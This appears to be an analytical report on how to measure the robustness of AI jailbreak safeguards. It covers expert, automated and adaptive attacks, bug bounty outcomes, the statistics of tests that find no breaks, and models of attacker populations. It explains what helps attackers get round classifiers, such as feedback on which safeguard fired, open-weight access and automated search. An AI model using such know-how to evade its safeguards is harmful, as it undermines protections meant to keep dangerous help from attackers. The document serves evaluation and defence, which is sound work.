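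Time alone does not explain the gap either. FAR.AI's first round alone involved 60,000 combinations of attack and request for each model. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from these searches let the model complete 83% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The model completed 10% with blocking on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% is a score against a fixed attack, because OpenAI reran a jailbreak it already knew about. The institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks with far less time.

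FAR.AI measured how much skill helps attackers who get no feedback. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's rate was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the expert tended to do best where random search did best, with a correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search could already find. On the two strongest models, the expert found no universal jailbreaks using experience alone.

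The remaining factors are feedback and access. Feedback is what an attacker learns from each attempt, and access determines how much of it the attacker can see. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 possible settings. Someone who tries 1,500 settings chosen in advance has a 15% chance of opening it. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the same person needs at most 40 tries. FAR.AI's attacks did not use feedback. An ordinary user can get some by seeing whether the system answered or refused. The institute's testers could also see which safeguard had flagged a request and why, which is closer to hearing every wheel click.

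OpenAI's reply is weaker if attackers can succeed without this extra information, and there is some evidence that they sometimes can. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is a black-box method, which means it uses the system's responses without access to its internal workings. The institute developed it before GPT-5.6 existed, so its success doesn't establish that an outsider could have broken that model. Outsiders who send many suspicious requests also risk losing their accounts, while authorised testers probably don't.

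The three kinds of help also differ in how long they would stay secret. The wording of a policy could leak once and remain useful for months. Live classifier labels are useful only while an attacker has access to them, which would require an accomplice or a continuing breach. Security engineers usually assume that the enemy knows how a system is designed, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. That assumption would cover the policy, but extending it to live labels would be hard to justify.

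Attackers also do better when they have access to the model itself. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This figure probably combines two effects, because people who run a model themselves can both alter it and switch off any separate classifiers.

### Attackers with help from AI

If AI could adapt attacks, people with little skill could attack as well as experts do. Early on, cheap programs found attacks on image classifiers more reliably than people could. But in 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that automated attacks on language models were slow, expensive and difficult to tune, and that expert humans routinely did better.

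The 2026 evidence on automated attacks is mixed. Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows that a program can now find universal jailbreaks in well-defended systems. OpenAI has also trained GPT-Red, a model that improves at attacking other models by practising against them. OpenAI says GPT-Red is currently best at prompt injection, so its results are limited evidence about misuse. But the 700,000-hour search achieved at most a 10% success rate on a system where human experts found effective jailbreaks within hours. The experts had privileged information, so this is not a fair comparison between people and machines.

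Attackers can already use AI models that won't refuse to help them. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft the harmful requests for its test. An attacker could use such a model to write and revise attacks on a better-defended one. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this speeds up a novice attacker. Such a measurement would be valuable because most tests still compare experts with fixed lists of attacks.

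### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The institute's measurements are the closest thing to a record of adaptive attacks over time. The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, but doesn't set a fixed percentage as FAR.AI does.

| System | Domain | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
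| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The rise in the time an expert needed to break the safeguards, from ten minutes to seven hours, is the best evidence that safeguards can improve against attackers who adapt. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the first system, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gains to developers' work on their safeguards, and found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

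If the time needed to break a model's safeguards had kept growing 40-fold every six months, it would have passed 250 hours by the next generation. The two cyber results don't show this growth, but they don't rule it out, because the domain changed and OpenAI gave the testers of GPT-5.6 Sol extra information. Breaking the biology safeguards of a model released in 2026 might take much longer than seven hours.

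Attackers also improve between tests. OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers carry knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If a safeguard becomes five times harder to break while the testers become five times better, the measured time to break it stays the same. The safeguard would then offer no more protection against attackers as skilled as those testers, but it would be five times harder for a first-time attacker to break, and the unchanged time would hide that gain.

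The fixed and timed tests do give consistent results for weak systems. The institute, like FAR.AI, finds that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent models, while experts need many hours to break others. A poor score against fixed attacks is therefore strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, since real attackers can do at least as well by copying those attacks. But a perfect score is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is strong, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have got a perfect score shortly after the institute's testers had broken it in every round.

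### An experiment that could separate the causes

To learn how much each advantage helps attackers, a developer would have to vary one at a time against a single, unchanging safeguard. It could keep a frozen copy for testers while patching the public version. It would randomly assign experts to ordinary access or to the privileged access that the institute had, and give both groups the same requests, judge and time limit of, say, 100 hours. Testing two groups of novices in the same way would show the effect of skill, and running FAR.AI's fixed attacks on the same copy would provide a baseline for all the groups.

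Suppose experts with privileged access typically need five hours. If the privileged information makes most of the difference, experts with ordinary access might typically need 500 hours, and OpenAI's reply would largely answer the institute's finding. But if ordinary feedback is nearly as good, they might need eight hours, and the reply would answer very little of it.

Ten testers per group would be enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose about two thirds of testers finish within a factor of three of the typical time. In the first case, only about one of the ten experts with ordinary access would succeed within the 100 hours, and in the second, nearly all would. But groups this small could not detect a small effect, because the estimated ratio between two groups' typical times would be uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

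One of OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations uses simulated attackers who adapt during a conversation, and reports how well the model resists them as their budget grows. But it tests the model without the classifiers and other layers that protect it in use, so it doesn't measure how much effort it would take to jailbreak the complete system.

An experiment on a single safeguard could measure how much access and skill help attackers, but not whether scores against fixed attacks predict scores against adaptive ones. To test that, testers would have to repeat the experiment on perhaps ten systems and check whether those that scored better against fixed attacks also lasted longer against adaptive attackers. Several of the systems would need to resist nearly all fixed attacks, since the disagreement is about systems like these.

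The first experiment would take at most 4,000 hours of testers' time, or $800,000 at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost about $700,000 at a hypothetical rate of $1 per processor hour.

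## What red teams and bounties show when they find little or nothing

Companies pay people to attack their safeguards adaptively, and several of these exercises have ended without a universal jailbreak. Developers cite such results when they release a model. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak reported by outsiders.

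A long search that finds nothing is evidence that a safeguard is hard to break. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, what they had to achieve, and how much more effort the public will make than they did.

### The main exercises

The best documented bounty is the one Sharma and colleagues ran on a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons their jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could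 then try again once.

Anthropic followed this with a week-long public demonstration in February 2025 that used eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar bounties on the successor systems, including the one Anthropic built for everyday use.

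Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (2026) describes two bounties run with Gray Swan, in which participants tried to get a model to carry out realistic hacking tasks. In one, members of the public attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards. The other targeted Fable 5 itself and was open only to verified participants.

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got its model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It repeated the offer for GPT-5 that August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, but for five questions. OpenAI vetted the entrants to each bounty and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings.

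| Exercise | Effort | Needed for full success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours | Ten answers with one jailbreak | None in 113 reports |
| Public demonstration | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Eight answers with one jailbreak | One universal jailbreak |
| Production classifiers | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Eight answers with one jailbreak | None, but one attack answered at least six |
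| Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | A jailbreak for most or all cyber tasks | None, but two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | A jailbreak for most or all cyber tasks | None, even for single tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | Vetted entrants, April to July 2026 | Five answers with one prompt | No outcome in OpenAI's July update |

In that update, ten weeks into the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It didn't say whether anyone had won. The increase might mean that nobody had won, or only that OpenAI wanted more applicants.

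Each zero in the table depends on what counted as success. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty set a single universal jailbreak as its goal. He thought a jailbreak for some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Nine of the 113 reports answered at least seven of the ten questions, so if a majority had been enough, the bounty would have found at least nine universal jailbreaks instead of none. Sharma and colleagues reply that the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many of their answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

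Similar disagreements followed the launch of Fable 5. A hacker claimed to have broken the model, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). 0DIN, which sells security services and so has an interest in a high count, claims that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked within hours of the release. Eleven narrow jailbreaks would be consistent with Anthropic's finding no universal one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted harmful answers of any kind. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, but that more got through than the overall figures suggest.

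### What zero breaks rule out

Suppose that people find breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT), as in the formula for exposure windows. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which a search this long would find nothing only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/T

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 hours of testing without a break imply an upper limit of one break per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends a million hours attacking the same safeguard, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 breaks, because the rule only excludes high rates.

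Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports, and they warn that participants may have overstated their time. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Across that interval, the limit falls from about 900 breaks per million hours to about 400.

The public demonstration, with a similar amount of effort, did produce a universal jailbreak. The two results are consistent, because if the true rate was one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find nothing about 44% of the time.

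Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at one in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. But if the production system were only as good as the oldest one, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak against the production system, but this is even weaker evidence. They found four against the oldest system, and at that rate they would find none in 198,000 attempts about 32% of the time. The production system may well be much better, but this test was too small to establish it. The researchers also changed the questions and payments for the later systems, so the attempts aren't fully comparable.

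### Where the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the rate stays constant, that future attackers are as skilled as the testers, and that they attack the same target.

In the public demonstration, the pass rate seems to have risen during the week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, a tester who stopped after the fifth day would have recorded about 2,600 hours without a pass, which gives an upper limit of one pass per 880 hours. Passes over the next two days would have come at about one per 260 hours, more than three times that limit. People may have learned what worked, or they may have needed several days to get through the levels.

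Differences in skill can make the total hours of testing almost meaningless. Suppose that ordinary participants find a break once in 100,000 hours and experts once in 50. A test with 2,990 ordinary hours and ten expert hours would produce no breaks about 80% of the time, and its organisers would then report an upper limit of one break per 1,000 hours. An expert who then worked for 100 hours would have an 86% chance of success. Similarly, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems after bounty participants had found none.

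Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". If that means about 100 hours, experts would find breaks at ten times the upper limit on the rate estimated from 3,000 hours of testing that found none.

The system tested can also differ from the one released. The prototype that survived Sharma and colleagues' bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a commercial product. Anthropic notes that participants in the public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards attacked a different model, couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. According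 to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026), OpenAI's bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding product.

A test of a classifier can also miss faults in the system around it. One report to the 2025 bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but an implementation error had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it. The researchers reasonably excluded this report from their count because they were testing the classifiers, but it would still belong in an estimate of the deployment failure probability.

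Some differences favoured the testers over real attackers. In the demonstration, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, feedback a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched them in a deployment. The bound can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

### The limit on what testing can show

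Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, where a catastrophic failure may have to be rarer than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone can support reliability claims only of about the same order as the amount of testing done.

Their reasoning is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. Suppose an analyst initially treats every rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours without one is

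T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the chance is one half. After 3,000 clean hours, the analyst should therefore give even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and only a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Raising that chance to 99% would take 99 million clean hours. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. At that rate, 99 million hours would cost about $2 billion.

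The comparison with aircraft undervalues red teaming in one respect. A test flight mostly repeats ordinary conditions, while a red-teamer looks for the conditions in which the safeguard fails, so an hour of expert attack may be worth many hours of casual attempts by the public. If each tester's hour is worth ten public hours, 3,000 hours of testing count as 30,000. This raises the chance that the safeguard gets through a million public hours without failing, but only to about 3%. The organisers would also need evidence for the factor of ten.

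### What a prior adds

A developer usually knows something about its safeguards before testing begins. It may have trained the classifiers on more data than their predecessors, or fixed every weakness it knew of. In a Bayesian analysis, this knowledge belongs in the prior, the distribution the analyst starts with. If the prior is favourable, even a modest test can support a strong claim.

Suppose a developer considers two possibilities equally likely before the test. Either the safeguard is strong, and testers find a break once in a million hours, or it is weak, and they find one every 1,000 hours. A strong safeguard would almost certainly survive 3,000 hours of testing, while a weak one would survive only 5% of the time. If the testers find no breaks in that time, the developer can be 95% confident that the safeguard is strong.

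That confidence comes mostly from leaving out every rate between the two. Suppose the developer adds a third possibility, one break per 10,000 hours, and gives each a prior probability of one third. A safeguard with that middle rate would survive the test 74% of the time, so the same clean result now leaves the developer only 56% confident that the safeguard is strong. The chance of getting through a million hours without a break falls from 35% to 21%, even though neither prior looks unreasonable on its face.

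A gamma prior, another common choice, is equivalent to adding imaginary test results to the real ones. If the imaginary results are one break in a million hours, then after 3,000 real hours without a break, the estimated rate becomes one per 1,003,000 hours. The developer could present this as a conclusion from its red-teaming, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the imaginary hours, and the real testing lowered it by only 0.3%.

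Littlewood and Strigini did not object to using other evidence, but they argued that anyone who claims far more reliability than the tests can support must already have had strong reasons to believe it. For AI safeguards, the most obvious evidence from outside the test is the record of earlier systems, which is discouraging because the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. An analyst could start from that record and argue for a lower failure rate, giving a reason for each adjustment so critics would know what to dispute.

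### Unclaimed rewards as prices

Organisers can also use an unclaimed bounty to estimate the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If nobody claims a $25,000 reward, finding one costs more than $25,000, provided that everyone who could do it for less would claim the reward. Schechter's rewards for software flaws depend on the same assumption. In OpenAI's bounties, only people the company had accepted could claim the reward.

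Someone accepted into a bounty program may also have a better use for a jailbreak than reporting it. A criminal group might pay more for it, and an attacker who wants the model's help would keep it. A legitimate researcher might prefer to publish the finding, which the non-disclosure agreement forbids. An academic whose career depends on publications could easily value publishing more than the bounty.

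The reward limits how much searching people will do. Suppose participants value their time at $100 an hour and care only about the prize. If ten equally skilled teams compete for $25,000 and expect one of them to win, each can expect $2,500, which justifies 25 hours of work, so the ten teams together work about 250 hours. By the rule of three, 250 hours without a success rule out only rates above about one break per 83 hours. If the teams thought there was an even chance of nobody winning, they would work half as long, and finding nothing would rule out only rates above about one break per 42 hours.

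A safeguard that is harder to break can produce weaker evidence, because participants who expect to fail stop trying. After 2,000 unsuccessful submissions to its private bounty on Fable 5, Anthropic continued the work as an hourly paid engagement, partly to keep people interested. Hourly pay costs more when nobody finds anything, but the organisers know that people did the work. Sharma and colleagues instead paid for partial success, which probably kept more people searching but also rewarded anyone who could score points without a real break.

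In 2017, Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied bounty programmes for ordinary software in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* They found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in a given programme. A newcomer brings different skills and may find what the others missed. Researchers also tend to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws are still left to find. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a month with few or no reports in an old bounty may mean only that the participants have gone elsewhere.

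This also suggests counting people as well as hours. Sharma and colleagues' 183 active participants worked about 26 hours each on average. If each person either has the right idea or doesn't, and more hours hardly help, the quantity to estimate is the share of people who could break the safeguard. With no successes among 183 people, the 95% upper limit on that share is about 1.6%, so up to about 160 of 10,000 similar people might succeed. Eighteen people working ten times as long, also with no successes, would have produced about the same number of hours but a limit of about 15%, or 1,500 in 10,000.

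A developer could learn more about the price of a jailbreak by raising the reward in steps until somebody claims it. If nobody claims $80,000 but somebody claims $160,000, the price for those participants is probably between the two. But a participant who expects the reward to rise has a reason to hold back a jailbreak, at the risk that somebody else will report it first. With only a few participants, that risk may be too small to make anyone hurry.

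### Estimating what nobody has found

When testers do find jailbreaks, the overlap between their findings contains information about how many remain. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds n₁ jailbreaks, another independently finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

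Suppose the first team finds 12 jailbreaks and the second finds 10, with four in common. The second team has found four of the first team's 12, or a third, so its 10 are probably about a third of all jailbreaks, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain.

This estimate assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. Suppose there are ten easy jailbreaks, which any competent team will find, and 100 hard ones, each of which a team has a 2% chance of finding. Each team finds about 12, and nearly all of the overlap is the ten easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 14, roughly the number already found, so the teams would conclude that hardly any remain when about 96 do. The error is worse when teams start from the same published techniques, because they tend to find the same jailbreaks.

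A small overlap is therefore more informative than a large one. If two capable teams each find ten jailbreaks and have only one in common, there are probably at least dozens more. Ordinary software also seems to have many undiscovered flaws. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of unreported software flaws and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such a collection within a year.

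Another method uses a single stream of reports. The chance that the next report describes a new jailbreak is roughly the share of reports so far that describe a jailbreak reported only once. If a bounty has received 20 reports, and five of them describe jailbreaks that appear in no other report, the chance is about 25%. This estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, doesn't require all jailbreaks to be equally easy to find. It assumes that the next report will come from similar people using similar methods, so it is of little use for predicting what an expert who joins later would find.

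Organisers could already collect the data for both methods. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks in the model. It could record how many reports duplicate earlier ones, and compare its own list of jailbreaks with 0DIN's eleven. Its searches would look fairly thorough if it already knew of ten of those, but not if it knew of only one, at least for the kind of jailbreak that 0DIN collects. Somebody would first have to decide when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

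Neither method works when nobody has found anything. Two teams that each find no jailbreaks have no overlap to measure, leaving only the rule of three. An organiser can avoid this problem by also counting lesser breaks, such as jailbreaks that get the model to answer only two or three questions. The overlap among these would indicate how thoroughly the teams had searched, but not how many universal jailbreaks exist.

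### What organisers should report

A statement that testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak leaves out most of what a reader needs to calculate a limit. Organisers could supply it without revealing any dangerous details:

- which model and safeguards people attacked, and every change made during the exercise
- how many people were active, how experienced they were, and how their hours were distributed
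- what they could see and do, including automation, rewinding and feedback from a grader
- how many attacks succeeded at several thresholds, with the judge's error rates
- when each success occurred, after how many hours, and how many people found the same thing
- what the organiser offered and paid, who could enter, and what they had to keep secret.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to this standard. They published the number of applicants and participants, a confidence interval for the hours, results at two levels of detail, and the faults in their own test. For the public demonstration, Anthropic also reported that its automatic grader had declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

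Reports should break down results by group of testers, because an hour of testing by experts isn't equivalent to an hour by newcomers. The breakdown also lets readers see which groups are missing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's next model before its release. If other testers find nothing in that model, the result will be weaker evidence than if the institute had also tested it and found nothing, because the institute has an unusually good record of finding jailbreaks.

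Organisers should also commit in advance to publishing the outcome, whatever it is. Suppose ten companies each run a 1,000-hour test, and testers find breaks in each product at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours. About four of the tests will find nothing. If only those four companies publish, readers will see 4,000 hours without a break and calculate an upper limit on the rate of one break per 1,300 hours, which is lower than the true rate. A non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings makes this selection hard to detect. OpenAI could keep every prompt and answer from the GPT-5.5 bounty secret and still publish how many people took part, how long they worked and how many of them succeeded.

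## Who attacks, how many there are and how hard they try

Even a well-reported test doesn't show who will attack the safeguard once it is in use. Suppose skilled testers need 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Whether anyone breaks the safeguard within a year also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and when they give up.

### One safeguard, different attackers

If breaking the safeguards took everyone exactly 200 hours, a thousand casual attackers who each give up after 20 hours would all fail, while twenty determined attackers each willing to spend 500 hours would all succeed.

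Search times vary, and a casual attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how they vary. If every hour brings the same 1 in 200 chance of success, the average search takes 200 hours, and a casual attacker who spends 20 hours has about a 9.5% chance of getting through. If the search instead has four stages that must be completed in order, each taking 50 hours on average, the average is still 200 hours, but hardly anyone finishes in 20.

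| Expected number who succeed | Same chance every hour | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 20 hours each | 95 | 0.8 |
| 20 people, 500 hours each | 18 | 20 |

If the chance of success is the same every hour, most of the danger comes from the casual attackers. If an attack has four stages, nearly all of it comes from the determined ones, though there is still about an even chance that at least one of the thousand casual attackers succeeds. A developer can tell which column applies if the red team reports when each tester succeeded rather than only the average time, because in the left-hand column about one tester in ten succeeds within the first 20 hours.

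The table also assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers. If all attackers work five times more slowly than the testers, about 20 casual and 8 determined ones succeed when the chance of success is the same every hour. With four stages, almost no casual attackers and about 3 determined ones succeed.

This changes if one person publishes a jailbreak. Suppose each of the thousand casual attackers is active for two weeks at a random time of year. If the developer takes five days to fix the jailbreak, about 52 of them will be active at some point while it works. If the fix takes thirty days, about 121 will be. If news of the jailbreak brings everyone back at once, all thousand get through, and the 200 hours no longer provide any protection.

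To estimate the risk, an analyst needs to know how many attempts attackers make each year, how skilled they are, how much money they have and how long they will keep trying. The estimate also depends on whether attackers can get other people's jailbreaks and what they could use instead of the model.

### A novice with $30,000

The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case works alone, has little or no experience in the relevant field and has less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. These definitions set the attacker's skill and budget, but Clymer and colleagues leave the number of attempts and the time people spend on them to expert judgement, and give no values for either.

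The $30,000 matters partly because a novice could use it to pay an expert to find a jailbreak. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes 200 hours to find would cost $20,000. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay.

A safety case that covers only novice attackers does not cover anyone else. When the UK AI Security Institute tested how far 14 language models would assist fraud, it considered non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. An organised group may have the money to buy a jailbreak and the staff to keep it working each time the safeguards are repaired.

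Other risk models also lack some of their inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the number of attacks a year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the harm from a success. For biology, it develops only the chance of success. It divides an attack into stages and multiplies together the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If AI raised the probability for one stage from 10% to 50% and left the others unchanged, the whole attack would be five times as likely to succeed. AI affects the physical stages less, although automated laboratories may change that. The paper states that it cannot produce an expected number of casualties, since it gives no number of attacks and no harm per attack.

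### Ten ransomware gangs

Cybercrime leaves more records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models developed mainly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The attackers come from a five-level scale. The lowest level is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, the middle level is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the highest level covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

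In their most detailed case, Murray and colleagues consider ten-person gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. These estimates assume that AI gives the gangs no real help.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
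| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, the most likely values give damage of about $102 million a year.

Even the figure of ten gangs rests on thin evidence. Murray and colleagues start with affiliates, the people and groups who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. One large supplier, LockBit, had about 190 affiliates at its peak. Guided by that number, they assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs target companies of the right size. They then use industry figures to estimate that about 40% of the remaining gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves nine or ten gangs.

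Attempts are even harder to count. The researchers estimated them from the gangs' working time (150 a year), from records of successful attacks (350) and from how often a gang needs a success to stay motivated (400), then settled on 200. They also found a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be 160,000 a year, or about 500 a day, for each of the roughly 3,000 people they think work as affiliates, so the count probably includes every scan or phishing email. The definition of an "attempt" also varies in work on AI safeguards, where it can mean a single query in a red team's records and a project of several weeks in a safety case.

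Successes leave better evidence because victims complain, gangs boast and police make arrests. Leaked LockBit records from early 2025 suggest four or five attacks a year per affiliate. Murray and colleagues also checked their result against the criminals' total income. If everyone in the business earned as much as these gangs do in the model, ransoms would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the model's overall scale but not each input, because twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total.

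To estimate how much damage AI adds, the researchers assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have broken its safeguards or are using a modified open-weight model. A developer would still have to estimate how many attackers get that access. It couldn't just multiply the added damage by the share of attackers who get access, because those who break a safeguard are probably more capable than average and would do more damage.

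Most of the AI-assisted estimates come from a language model playing five security experts. For the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the ransomware case is about $103 million a year, but the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Nine human experts who estimated the same case expected much larger increases in damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how wide that range is.

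### Forecasts of biological attacks

Biology has far fewer past cases to count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that somebody might steal a pathogen for malicious purposes once every 50 to 200 years, and notes that critics heavily contest such figures because they rest on so many assumptions.

Some researchers skip the individual inputs and ask people to forecast the outcome. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

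A forecast like this doesn't show how much a broken safeguard could add to the risk. To take two invented cases, the 0.3% could come from three attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, or from three attempts a century, each with a 10% chance. If AI made every attempt succeed, there would be three epidemics a year in the first case and three a century in the second. A safeguard that withholds skill can therefore prevent much more harm where many people try and fail for lack of skill than where hardly anyone tries.

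GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimate on historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It considers the effect of AI raising the share of capable science and engineering undergraduates by ten percentage points. Nearly all of those students would never hurt anyone, so the result depends on the few who would. If AI gave a million more people the ability to make a weapon, there would be one extra attempt a year if one in a million of them tried each year, but only one a century if one in a hundred million did.

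*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also separates what attackers can do from what they are willing to do. The paper argues that the main obstacle to creating a destructive worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, is developing the rare kind of exploit it needs. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

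### What AI does to skill and persistence

Experiments with volunteers can measure skill more directly. *Script Kiddie Uplift* compared novices who received code written by AI with novices who had only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at tasks in eight scenarios. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. AI helped, but the study is too small to show whether the advantage was slight or substantial.

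RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a study of novices and people with technical training, in which AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain of attack steps. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If that also happens outside a study, the model adds attackers by helping some people who would have given up, so an estimate can't treat the number of attackers as a fixed input. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study also expected AI to increase the number of attackers. The number of ransomware gangs they thought most likely was 12 with the AI of October 2025 and 18 with AI that could do every task in the benchmarks, up from a baseline of 10.

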